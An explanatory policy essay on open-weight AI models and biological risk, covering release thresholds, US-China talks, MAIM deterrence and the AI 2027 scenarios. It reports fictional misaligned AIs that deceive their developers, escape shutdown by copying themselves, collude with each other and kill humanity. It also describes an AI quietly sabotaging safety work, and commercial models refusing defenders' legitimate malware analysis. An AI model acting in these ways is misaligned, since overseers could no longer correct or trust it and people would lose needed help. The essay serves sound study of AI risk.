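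Defenders may also need help that commercial models refuse to give. After an OpenAI model broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the platform's staff tried to investigate with commercial American models. The models refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so the staff used a Chinese open-weight model instead, as Hall describes in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*. The staff ran this model themselves, which also kept sensitive material away from other companies.

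A public health laboratory investigating a suspicious outbreak could face similar obstacles. Its questions might resemble an attacker's, and it might be unable to send patients' data abroad. But it might not need a model that everyone can download. Commey suggests that organisations responding to emergencies could keep a vetted model on their own computers, or that companies could relax their safeguards for identified responders. Either arrangement would help a well-known laboratory more than a small one that nobody has vetted.

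Access matters especially in countries that cannot build their own models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a count of only 30 countries with public cloud computing sites that had the chips used for advanced AI. The United States had about three-quarters of the world's computing power in large AI clusters, and China about 15%. Open models let organisations elsewhere adapt AI to local languages and needs without depending on a foreign company that could raise its prices or cut them off.

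Many of these organisations need models small enough for ordinary servers and could not run Kimi K3 themselves. A restriction on only the most capable models would therefore affect them less than a general ban. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues for treating advanced open models separately from the rest, and for requiring safety assurances before developers release powerful ones. This distinction will become harder to maintain as small models improve.

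Gomes also argues that restrictions may push people towards services with less oversight. The evidence includes chip smuggling and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that their employees were using prohibited AI tools. This shows that people get round restrictions when they want a product, as scientists did when Claude refused them, but it is weak evidence of whether would-be bioterrorists would do the same or how long it would take them.

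Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubts that American restrictions could stop capable models from spreading, because people who wanted to do harm could find comparable models elsewhere. Chinese developers already have a large share of the market. Hall cites a Mozilla report that seven of the ten most-used models in August on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight. Stoica's point is a strong argument against a rule that binds only American companies, and it is also a reason to seek an agreement that includes China.

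### Proposed thresholds for release

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sets out detailed recommendations from Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models. It recommends lower capability thresholds for open models than for closed ones, because a developer cannot monitor an open model or limit who uses it. An ability that is acceptable behind a company's safeguards may be too dangerous to release openly.

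They would sort models into three zones:

| Zone | Level of risk | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even if people modify the model | Release the weights |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with further precautions | Release in stages or limit access to approved users |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend the release |

Developers would judge a model by the most dangerous version a well-resourced group could make from it. They would also consider how well society could cope with misuse, so a model might be acceptable only if DNA screening were reliable. Periodic reviews would check whether small increases in risk had added up to a large one.

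Such reviews address the main weakness of marginal risk, but the framework relies on an overall judgement instead of a numerical limit. Z.AI and other developers would still make that judgement about their own products, and they have commercial reasons to rate them green. The framework recommends outside audits for the most capable models, which would help if the auditors could delay a release.

Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. It first let vetted security partners test the model, then opened access through its own service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Moonshot waited much less time, making Kimi K3 available to download 11 days after its launch. A staged release gives the developer time to find problems while it can still withdraw the model, but this helps only if the developer is willing to stop the release.

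Developers can also make an open model safer by removing dangerous material from its training data, since users cannot easily restore knowledge that a model never had. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which this filtering was ten times as effective against harmful retraining as defences added later. However, Casper and colleagues describe mixed results, and filtering can remove material that legitimate scientists need. Reflection filtered some personal and sexual content out of Beam's data and says its future filters will target individual harms.

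If a developer ignores its own threshold, governments have few established ways to intervene. Zhang notes that British and American government bodies have recognised restrictions on open release as one of the strongest possible safeguards, but that there is no clear process for deciding when to impose them. Officials would need more confidence in the tests than current methods can provide, and they would have to act before the release, when they have the least evidence.

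### The US-China talks

One country's restrictions have limited reach while developers in another keep releasing open-weight models. Commey points out that American chip controls may slow the training of future Chinese models but cannot stop a Chinese company from releasing one it has already trained. China regulates AI services offered to its own public, but those rules do not cover copies of a model abroad.

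The US and Chinese governments agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to begin a new round of talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). By July, the talks were expected to cover the risks of open models, among other subjects, according to *US-China AI rivalry, part 1* (Li, 2026). Li also reported, in *US-China AI rivalry, part 2*, that the Chinese government was considering controls on model weights. Such controls could reduce the supply of Chinese open models whether or not the talks succeed.

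American and Chinese officials discussed AI again in September during trade consultations, which China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called candid and constructive. Later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of advanced AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. They planned the next exchange for November (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

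The details were still vague in the middle of that month. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted each country to be able to alert the other quickly when one of its own models was involved in a serious incident. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* found no public statement of who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after a warning. On 24 November the Chinese news outlet Caixin still said the next round of talks was due that month.

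Biological risk is a plausible subject for agreement between the United States and China, because an epidemic could spread to both countries wherever it began. Brookings' *From Geneva* describes AI-enabled biological risk as a shared concern in a discussion of official and unofficial talks between the two. Trust is limited, though. The US government ordered its civilian agencies to remove the Chinese developer DeepSeek's products from their systems shortly before the World Internet Conference met in Wuzhen in November, according to *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026), a report by the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online.

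An incident channel would have limited use for open models because developers cannot recall weights once they are public, though a warning could still help health authorities prepare. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece on what the two countries should discuss next, Gilad Abiri proposes the duties developers must meet before releasing a system. For open models, an agreement on those duties would have to settle which tests count, what baseline to use, and how each government could check that the other's developers had complied.

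## Deterrence between rival states: the Superintelligence Strategy of 2025

Any agreement between the United States and China on open models would need a way to make both governments keep to it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed one in *Superintelligence Strategy*, published that March. They expect rival states to deter one another by threatening to sabotage the most dangerous AI projects. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit; Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang was then running the AI company Scale AI.

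*Superintelligence Strategy* is mainly about superintelligence, which it defines as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It also argues for keeping AI that could help make biological weapons away from terrorists, and argues that states could cooperate on this while competing in other ways.

### The case for threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that if only one state had superintelligence, it might invent new weapons faster than anyone could respond, and perhaps find a way to neutralise its rivals' nuclear forces. The rivals could not rely on a promise that it would use this power peacefully, and they would also be in danger if it lost control of the system. They would therefore have strong reasons to stop the project before it succeeded. They might begin with spying and covert sabotage, then move on to open cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres.

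If every state expects this response, none has much to gain from racing for dominance. The proposal calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. The resemblance is limited, because nuclear deterrence threatens to punish an attack after it happens, while MAIM threatens to disable a project in advance. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, compares MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

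The 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy* describes sabotage of rival AI projects as feasible because leading projects at the time had poor security, fragile supply chains and data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. The threat of sabotage is meant mainly to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors without human involvement.

Under this plan, states would still compete by using AI to strengthen their economies and armed forces. Hendrycks and his co-authors call the combination of deterrence, non-proliferation and competition a "multipolar strategy". They prefer it to leaving AI developers alone, relying on a voluntary pause, or letting one state race for a monopoly.

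### Would the threats work?

Deterrence of this kind depends on states seeing what their rivals are doing, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than the proposal suggests. A government that missed a breakthrough would respond too late, and one that acted on a false alarm could start a war. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor information is dangerous, but reply that any race to superintelligence would have this problem. They want states to inspect each other's data centres and verify where chips are. They also want states to begin with mild responses, so that each side learns what the other will not tolerate.

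Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone, because a state loses much the same thing whether it halts its own project or a rival sabotages it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a determined state would at least have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down, and might avoid the riskiest methods. This is a smaller benefit than preventing superintelligence, although they do not believe that any state would press on.

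"Superintelligence Strategy" is less convincing on attribution (working out who carried out an attack). It argues that MAIM does not depend on attribution, since sabotage stops a project whether or not the victim knows who was responsible. But it also proposes using early acts of sabotage to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. That warning fails if the rival does not know who sent it, and the rival might blame the wrong country.

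Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, estimates the chance that such threats would slow AI development by at least six months. The estimate takes the case in which the United States leads and China tries to stop it:

| Condition | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | 70% |
| If so, China takes action that delays American AI by at least six months | 60% |
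| If so, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war | 60% |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25%. These probabilities are one person's judgements. Adding ten percentage points to each would raise the result to 39%, and subtracting ten from each would lower it to 15%.

The political scientist James Fearon questions the starting point, doubting that even superintelligence would let a state disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival. The attacker would have to destroy every hidden submarine and mobile launcher at about the same time, or build a nearly perfect defence, and could never test the plan under real conditions. The rival could also respond by hiding its weapons better or finding other ways to deliver them. Fearon's paper appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues that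 RAND commissioned with Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania.

If Fearon is right, nuclear-armed states have much less reason to attack each other's data centres. But Karl Mueller of RAND points out in the same collection that leaders' fear of a disarming strike could lead to war even if such a strike were impossible.

### Why rivals might cooperate against terrorists

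Fearon expects the worst effects on national security to come from the "democratization" of weapons of mass destruction, as individuals and small groups gain abilities that few people have now. Fearon considers it obvious that, among about eight billion people, more than one would try to release a deadly pathogen if AI let anyone make one. Fearon rejects much of the reasoning behind MAIM but shares the proposal's concern about terrorism.

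Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the spread of AI systems with a virologist's skills would lower the barriers to a catastrophic attack. They think governments should focus on limiting what terrorists can do, because threats may not change what terrorists want. In the risk equation, deterrence mainly reduces the number of people who want to attack, and non-proliferation reduces the share of them who can.

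In an essay for Bertherat, Krasny and colleagues' *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, a collection that the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) published in December 2024, Yassif and colleagues had already made a similar distinction for biological weapons in general. They argue that states have so much money and expertise that outsiders can hardly prevent them from developing such weapons, so the best approach is to change their incentives. Terrorists usually have fewer resources, which makes it more practical to restrict their access to equipment and expertise. Some also have aims that no threat or reward could change. They quote the biosecurity expert Lawrence Kerr as saying that there were once 3,000 named apocalyptic groups worldwide.

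Rival states share an interest in this kind of restriction because any of them could suffer from an attack, wherever it began. *Superintelligence Strategy* cites efforts to secure nuclear material as a precedent. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid to secure and dismantle weapons in the former Soviet states under the Nunn–Lugar programme. It helped a recent enemy because stolen weapons would have threatened both sides.

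Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to track advanced AI chips much as they track the uranium and plutonium used in bombs. They also want developers to protect model files from theft, and they rule out releasing open-weight models with the abilities of an expert virologist.

By one measure, developers have already crossed that line, since Kimi K3 and Beam both scored far above experts on a virology troubleshooting test. People can dispute whether such a score is enough, so states that want to enforce a limit need to agree on how to measure it before a model reaches it.

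### Deterring an attacker who may have nothing to lose

Threats of punishment deter only attackers who expect to be identified and have something to lose. A government could lose territory, its economy or its hold on power. A lone attacker may expect to die, and a terrorist group may want public credit for the attack.

Gregory Lewis, a biosecurity researcher who contributed to the NTI collection, concludes that attribution can deter only attacks that depend on secrecy. Lewis guesses that the prospect of a covert attack accounts for about half of the motivation to seek biological weapons, and that good attribution could remove at most half of that. By these guesses, attribution could reduce biological weapons activity worldwide by at most 25%, and Lewis puts the likely reduction between 10% and 25%. The estimate is speculative and mainly about states. The effect on lone attackers and terrorist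 groups is probably smaller.

Some individuals do have reasons to stay hidden. If investigators were right about Bruce Ivins, the sender of the 2001 anthrax letters had a career to protect and took care not to be caught. Fear of discovery might deter other insiders like him. But the long investigation shows how slow attribution can be.

Even against states, deterrence works only if the attacker can be identified, the victim or its allies are willing to respond, and the attacker expects them to. The United Nations Secretary-General can order an investigation into the suspected use of chemical or biological weapons. According to Yassif and colleagues, by 2023 the Secretary-General had done so three times for chemical weapons and never for biological ones. In Syria, a separate UN body set up to identify those responsible for chemical attacks closed after Russia voted against renewing its mandate.

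Some governments rely on the much stronger threat of nuclear retaliation. European Leadership Network's *Deterrence without destruction* notes that all the permanent members of the UN Security Council except China keep open the option of a nuclear response to major non-nuclear attacks. This might restrain a hostile government or make it hesitate to help a terrorist group, but it doesn't threaten a lone attacker who has no state backing.

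MAIM aims to stop states from building superintelligence, so it does not fill this gap. It could affect bioterrorism indirectly if it gave governments the means to enforce an agreement on dangerous models. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that once states had built up MAIM's system of inspections and threats, they could use it to enforce stricter limits. These might include a limit on open-weight virology models. However, a government would have to carry out its threat before a model was released, and it might be unwilling to risk war with a nuclear power over a model that could someday help a terrorist.

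### Counting chips and copying files

The comparison with nuclear material is strongest for chips. Only a few companies can make advanced chips, and each chip can be in only one place at a time. Training a leading model takes so many chips that a government has a reasonable chance of locating them.

The comparison fails for published model files, because no inspector could find every copy. A terrorist does not need to train a model, so tracking chips would mostly help by limiting how many developers could build a dangerous one. Governments could then focus on what those developers release.

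Tracking could also make the largest models harder to run privately, because buying enough chips for Kimi K3 might attract attention. But Beam is much smaller, and small models keep improving. Tracking that can detect a huge training project may still miss one person using a few chips.

The proposal's two main aims also conflict on security. Sabotage works best when AI projects are easy to observe and attack. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise states not to protect their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. For the same reason, Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM should avoid the highest level of cybersecurity. But files that are easier for a foreign government to steal may also be easier for criminals to steal.

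A middle level of security might keep out terrorists but not a major power's spies. Anthropic's stronger protections of May 2025, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers, are close to this level. This level would be enough only if governments that stole models guarded them well and never passed them on.

Miles Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that rivalry already leads AI companies to cut corners on safety and security, and that the consequences will become more serious as AI makes biological weapons easier to develop. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to compete while also restricting dangerous AI, but a government anxious about falling behind may find it hard to slow its own companies for the sake of a shared interest.

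An arms-control treaty would also be difficult to verify. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the same collection that AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its military and civilian uses are closely connected and often look identical, so inspectors would have to see much secret military and commercial work. In NTI's collection, Volpe puts biotechnology in the same zone. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI recognisably different from civilian AI. This might reduce suspicion between governments, but it would do little about terrorists, who are more likely to misuse an ordinary civilian model.

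### What draws states towards biological weapons

Superintelligence Strategy treats keeping biological weapons from terrorists as an interest that states share, but states may want such weapons for themselves. The most comprehensive unclassified study, which NTI's collection cites, counted 44 countries that others had suspected of pursuing biological weapons since 1915. Of these, 23 had or probably had a programme at some point, three only considered one, and 18, about two-fifths of the total, probably never had one.

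A state can start a weapons programme because it wrongly suspects a rival of having one. Patchy knowledge of Germany's sabotage operations against animals in the First World War encouraged several other states to start biological weapons programmes, according to Bertherat and colleagues at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention are supposed to reduce such fears by exchanging reports on their research, but by December 2023, 47 of them had never submitted one.

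AI could add to the suspicion. Experts who read Anthropic's account of scientists using Claude disagreed about whether it described weapons research or ordinary science. A government with similarly incomplete information about a rival's research may assume it is for weapons, especially if the government already fears the rival's progress in AI.

Yassif and colleagues write that a state might also want biological weapons to damage an enemy's economy while denying responsibility, or as a cheaper substitute for nuclear weapons. The second motive could become stronger if a state without nuclear weapons thought that a rival's AI was about to leave it defenceless. MAIM would reduce this fear if it preserved a balance of power, but could increase the fear if it led to repeated sabotage and failed to stop the race.

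### Why a pandemic weapon might be useless to a state

The philosophers Emma Curran and Nir Eyal think the most dangerous biological weapons should also be the least attractive to governments. Their essay in the NTI collection concerns engineered pathogens that spread easily and kill many of the people they infect. A state that released one against a distant enemy would probably infect its own citizens and leaders too.

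Curran and Eyal infer from this that such a weapon would not even work as a deterrent. If everyone knows a state cannot use the weapon without harming itself, its threat to do so is not credible. Its rivals have no need to match the weapon, so there is no reason for an arms race. Possessing it would still risk an accident or theft. Curran and Eyal therefore suggest that international organisations explain this reasoning to governments, which would cost very little.

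The argument does not cover weapons such as anthrax, which barely spread from person to person. It is also weaker if a state can protect its own people. Curran and Eyal give the example of a vaccine that protects 97% of a population from a disease that would otherwise kill everyone. In a country of 100 million, three million people would still die, which is enough to deter most governments but perhaps not one facing destruction. A better vaccine would reduce the deaths further and weaken the deterrent. AI that speeds up vaccine development would make the world safer from terrorists and natural pandemics, but a state that used it secretly could find a biological attack more tempting. Curran and Eyal doubt that any state could develop a very effective vaccine and give it to its whole population without others noticing.

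A government might also seem reckless enough to use the weapon anyway. Curran and Eyal reply that it would have to build this reputation through years of harmful decisions, which hardly any state would accept. They assume that leaders care at least about their own safety and calculate reasonably well. Lewis is less confident, because personal dictatorships may be more likely to seek biological weapons and more prone to misjudgement.

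Fearon also thinks governments are somewhat less worrying than individuals, because they are restrained by the danger to their own population, mutual deterrence and arms control. A weapon that harmed only one ethnic group would remove part of this restraint, but Fearon suspects that human genetic variation and the complexity of immune systems would make such a weapon hard to create. None of these restraints applies to someone who wants to kill as many people as possible, including themselves.

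### Resilience instead of threats

Some researchers at RAND would rely less on sabotage. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes that the United States and China both show restraint, reassure each other and become more resilient. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) emphasises making the US AI industry better able to withstand an attack, which would give rivals less reason to launch one. This is nearly the opposite of MAIM, which depends on AI projects remaining vulnerable.

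Resilience against biological attacks has the advantage of not requiring anyone to identify the attacker or understand their motives. Good defences might also discourage some attackers.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley warns in NTI's collection against relying on this last effect. Defences against biological weapons are generally weak, so governments that advertise their defences to deter attackers may instead encourage states and terrorists to seek such weapons. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would rather emphasise how much biological weapons programmes cost and how little they tend to achieve, as in the case of Aum Shinrikyo's failed programme. But this message becomes less persuasive if AI makes such failures less likely.

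## Whether many competing AIs favour attack or defence: AI 2027 and Buterin's reply

Defences against epidemics would also matter if the attacker were an AI system with aims of its own. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) describe such an attack in *AI 2027*, a widely discussed scenario about the next few years. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replied that they had overlooked how much AI would also help defenders.

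### The race ending of AI 2027

AI 2027 follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. Its five authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and the blogger Scott Alexander. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis, and on comments from over 100 people. Humanity dies in one of the scenario's two endings, which they call the "race" ending.

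In autumn 2027 OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their best model, Agent-4, is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those its developers intended. DeepCent is only two months behind, so a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using the model. Agent-4 then designs a successor that serves Agent-4 instead of OpenBrain. The successor wins the trust of American officials and gains control of factories and weapons. China's leading AI, which is also misaligned, gains similar influence in Beijing.

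In AI 2027, the two AIs prefer not to fight each other. In 2029 they persuade both governments to replace them with a jointly designed system, Consensus-1. It is supposed to serve both countries but actually carries out a compromise between the two AIs, and it has no rival. In mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way of its expanding factories.

The biological attack in AI 2027 comes at the end, when the AI already dominates the economy, the armed forces and politics, so the scenario is mainly about how an AI could gain that much power. AI 2027 says that its uncertainty grows substantially after 2026. In November 2025 its authors added that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AI that matches humans at most tasks, but that their median estimates were somewhat later.

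### Buterin's objection

Buterin published his reply in July 2025. Kokotajlo (2025) reposted it with comments in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, and other researchers joined the discussion.

Buterin expects slower progress than AI 2027 describes, but he accepts its dates for the sake of argument. He objects that the scenario makes the leading AI almost all-powerful while everyone else's defences barely improve. In the scenario, medicine can cure cancer and ageing by 2029, and Buterin thinks a world with such medicine would also be much better at stopping epidemics. And if the strongest AI can cover the land with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to fit buildings with sensors and air filters.

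Buterin estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of airborne diseases fourfold, prompt warnings to infected people threefold, and a modest boost to immunity by a factor of 1.5. Together they would cut it 18-fold (4 × 3 × 1.5). A person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune, so even measles would stop spreading or come close to it. The figures are rough guesses, and multiplying them assumes each measure works as well alongside the others as it does alone. Clean air in offices, for example, prevents fewer infections if infected people have already gone home.

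Buterin does not expect people to come through a biological war with an AI unharmed. But an AI that already holds a powerful position has something to lose, so he thinks a high chance of even partial failure could deter it from attacking.

These defences can work only if the leading AI does not control every local police force and health authority, cannot hack every country's defences at once, and cannot persuade people that they don't need to defend themselves. Buterin is more optimistic than most security experts about defending against hacking, because he expects software developers to use AI to find the flaws in their programs before releasing them. To counter manipulation, he wants people, starting with politicians and officials, to have an AI on their own devices that is loyal to them.

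Buterin concludes that helping one well-meaning developer win the race is dangerous, because nobody could stop its AI if it turned out to be misaligned. He also thinks that general hostility to open models becomes riskier, since sharing technology helps maintain a balance of power. He would still slow the development of superintelligence. In a world without a dominant power, he wants most defences to protect potential victims ("armor the sheep") instead of hunting down every attacker.

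### Kokotajlo's answers

Kokotajlo agrees with much of this. He expects a real takeover would be messier than the one in the scenario, and he shares Buterin's worry about relying on a single dominant AI. They disagree mainly about who would build the defences.

Kokotajlo accepts that a company with a trustworthy AI could protect people against a particular kind of attack, such as a biological one. But he expects the leading companies to have bought, joined or crushed their competitors by then, leaving power too concentrated. In AI 2027's race ending, the only AIs advanced enough to build the defences are misaligned.

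He also thinks that a defender six months behind the leader would probably lose. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of one another, but at least one of them would need a trustworthy AI. He expects that making an AI trustworthy would set a company back more than three months.

Tom Davidson, another participant, replied that a six-month delay seems fine because an AI takeover would require physical infrastructure that takes years to build. This is a good point about robot armies and factories, but it is less reassuring about biological weapons, which need far less equipment.

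Kokotajlo argues that a misaligned AI could also hold back defences without being detected. It could run many impressive safety projects and neglect the few that would stop it. Davidson suggests asking human experts for their own list of the 50 most promising projects and treating a glaring omission from the AI's list as a warning. Kokotajlo doubts that a company's staff would agree on what an omission meant, especially if its leaders already trusted the AI.

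Kokotajlo points out that a country whose defences against disease worked might still lose, because it would then face the AI's robots and drones. He also objects to Buterin's preference for armour, arguing that societies deal with murder by catching murderers because giving everyone body armour would not be feasible. He would choose between approaches case by case, and for superintelligence he thinks the best strategy is to make sure the most powerful AIs are trustworthy.

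In the same discussion, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, raised the more practical objection that defences do not get built just because they are possible. He added that even Covid-19 did not lead to massive investment in fast ones. This is a serious problem for Buterin's argument, since air filters only help if someone pays for and installs them.

### A scenario with closer rivals

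Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, later published a scenario with more competition, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). Two American companies are only a month behind OpenBrain at the start of 2027, and one of them develops an AI that is mostly aligned with its developers' intentions. By the time the US government orders OpenBrain to shut down Agent-4, copies of it have already escaped. Agent-4 allies itself with China's leading AI and offers help to governments that fear American dominance.

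The two misaligned AIs build up conventional and biological weapons, but they estimate only a 10% chance of taking over the world, so they use the weapons to bargain instead. In a secret deal with the aligned AI, they agree to leave Earth alone in return for three-quarters of the rest of the universe. Humanity survives and gets the remaining quarter.

Competition helps in this story because it produces a trustworthy AI, which has most of America's computing power when the crisis comes. But competition also makes more than a dozen countries afraid of falling behind, so they accept Agent-4's help, and Agent-4 spreads copies of itself to criminals and terrorists.

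The scenario offers mixed lessons. Racing leaves less time for safety work, but early commercial releases may alert the public to the danger. A wider variety of AIs makes it more likely that some will be aligned and that some will be misaligned. An aligned AI can count on human support and doesn't need to keep up a deception, but a misaligned one can break the law, act without permission, and focus on whatever area favours attack over defence.

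The happy ending is weak evidence that competition is safe, because the author chose it. They are more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team, and they let the deal hold largely because that was easier to model than a world war. Kokotajlo found the events a little too fast and too optimistic, although he said similar things often happen in the group's tabletop exercises.

The scenario also suggests a limit to Buterin's idea of deterrence. Its misaligned AIs expect the United States to overtake them and make them irrelevant, so they are willing to risk destruction for a small chance of victory. Good defences are more likely to deter an AI that is secure in its position than one that expects to lose it.

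### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Buterin's remark about wolves refers to an older debate about how to protect a world in which a few people could destroy a great deal. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) gives the example of do-it-yourself biology tools that would let anyone with basic training in biology kill millions. Bostrom's hypothesis is that at some level of technology, civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless the world changes how it governs itself.

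*Civilizational vulnerabilities*, a summary of Bostrom's paper, quotes his definition of devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. Today 15% is about 1.2 billion people, some 80 times the excess deaths from Covid-19 in 2020 and 2021.

Bostrom describes three features of the present world that would make such a technology so dangerous. Police cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something that almost everyone opposes. Countries have no reliable way to solve problems that require them all to cooperate. And people's motives vary so widely that a few might want the destruction. He thinks that protecting a vulnerable world in general would require much stronger preventive policing and global governance. He therefore sees the hypothesis as relevant to the case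 for mass surveillance and for a world order with a single dominant power. He does not try to prove the hypothesis.

The policing might have to be so extensive because even rare failures add up over time. Suppose that a million people are able to cause a catastrophe and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying in any given year, so there is one attempt a year on average. If the police stopped 99% of attempts, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 50 years would still be about 39%. Broad defences could make up for much of what the police miss. If they contained nine-tenths of the attacks that got through, the chance would fall to about 5%.

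In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a response to an earlier version of the paper, Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance. Buterin objects that a hegemon's methods cannot work without a hegemon. If one state tries to police everyone, its rivals may feel threatened and arm themselves. A powerful AI could also take over a central surveillance system and turn it against the public.

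Bostrom's hypothesis is true if there is even one dangerous technology that small groups can use and nobody can defend against, so Buterin's approach has to work against every dangerous technology that small groups can use, including ones nobody has thought of yet. Buterin's case is stronger for airborne diseases than for weapons in general, because air filters work even when nobody knows which germ is in the air.

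### A model of attack, defence and lag

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use a simple model to study what they call the polarity problem: whether one powerful AI will disable all the others or several will survive. The model depends on three quantities:

- attack time, which is how long an AI needs to plan and carry out an attack;
- defence time, which is how long its rival needs to prepare a defence;
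- lag, which is how far the rival's development trails the attacker's.

An attack by the leading AI succeeds if:

*attack time < defence time + lag*

In one of their examples, an attack takes 30 units of time on average, a defence takes 3, and the lag is 15, so the defender is usually ready after 18 units, well before the attack. Allowing for some uncertainty in each quantity, the attack has about a 0.3% chance of success. In another example, the lag is 60 and an attack takes 6, so the attacker is almost certain to win.

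More rivals can speed up defence by shortening the lag between the leading AI and its closest rival. Suppose an attack using the leading AI takes 60 days to prepare, and a defence using the rival takes 40. If the rival is 90 days behind, the defence won't be ready until day 130, and the attack will succeed. If more developers enter the race and the closest rival is 15 days behind, the defence will be ready on day 55, five days before the attack.

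But if a defence takes 70 days, even a rival with no lag will be ten days too late. In that case, more developers only add more potential attackers. If each developer's AI has an independent 2% chance of launching an attack in a given year, the chance of at least one attack that year is about 4% with two developers and 33% with 20.

Competition therefore helps most when defence is already faster than attack and the lag is the main problem. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein draw on cybersecurity research suggesting that attackers have the advantage when both sides spend little. Defenders may gain the advantage as spending rises, because they can eventually find and fix most of their weaknesses. In biology, indoor air cleaning that is already installed defends with no delay, which is a good reason for Buterin to emphasise defences that people can install in advance.

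The model also suggests that having many rivals discourages attacks. An AI that wants to dominate has to defeat all of them, may not know whether it is in the lead, and may leave itself open to attack while it is attacking someone else. This would not restrain a terrorist who does not want to dominate or expect to survive.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein designed the model for conflicts between AIs, and think an AI's attempt to overpower humanity would be more like a conventional war. The model therefore applies to biological weapons only by analogy. It also assumes that AIs do not bargain, since each could bluff about its strength or break its promises. In both AI Futures scenarios, the AIs solve this problem by jointly designing a new AI to enforce their deal.

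### Concentrated and dispersed power

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer a world with several powerful AIs. They imagine that each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned. If one AI defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of a friendly ruler. If many survive, about a tenth of them will be aligned, and people may be able to form alliances with some of the rest.

If each AI has a 10% chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one of 20 independent AIs is aligned is about 88% (1 − 0.9^20). But Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher who commented on Buterin's reply, points out that even hundreds of companies would probably train their AIs with similar methods and data. If the AIs all shared the same faults, the chance could be as low as 10%, however many there were. A few aligned AIs are also not enough if biological attack is easier than defence, because a single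 misaligned AI could cause an epidemic that the others failed to stop.

Lukas Finnveden, who took part in the same discussion, thinks several misaligned AIs would probably be able and willing to overthrow humanity together and divide the gains. Davidson replied that one of them might do better by informing on the rest, since people could offer it a legally guaranteed reward. Finnveden supports trying such deals, but he doubts that people would offer enough, or that they could tell which of several much cleverer AIs was being honest.

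All of this concerns AIs with aims of their own. If AIs reliably obey their users, the danger comes from the users, and competition has different effects:

| | One company or state dominates | Many rivals |
|---|---|---|
| AIs obey their users | The dominant power can restrict dangerous help, but nobody can restrain it | More people can get dangerous help, and more can build defences |
| AIs have aims of their own | One misaligned AI could be impossible to stop | Aligned AIs may protect people, or misaligned ones may join forces |

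*AI 2027* also includes an example of the danger from users. In July 2027 OpenBrain releases a cheaper model, Agent-3-mini, and outside testers find that an altered version can guide amateurs towards a biological weapon. The US government thinks that terrorists who obtained the model's files would have a significant chance of destroying civilisation. The safeguards hold as long as the model runs on OpenBrain's own computers. An attack of this kind could happen even with an aligned AI, because it requires only a user with bad intentions and a model that follows instructions.

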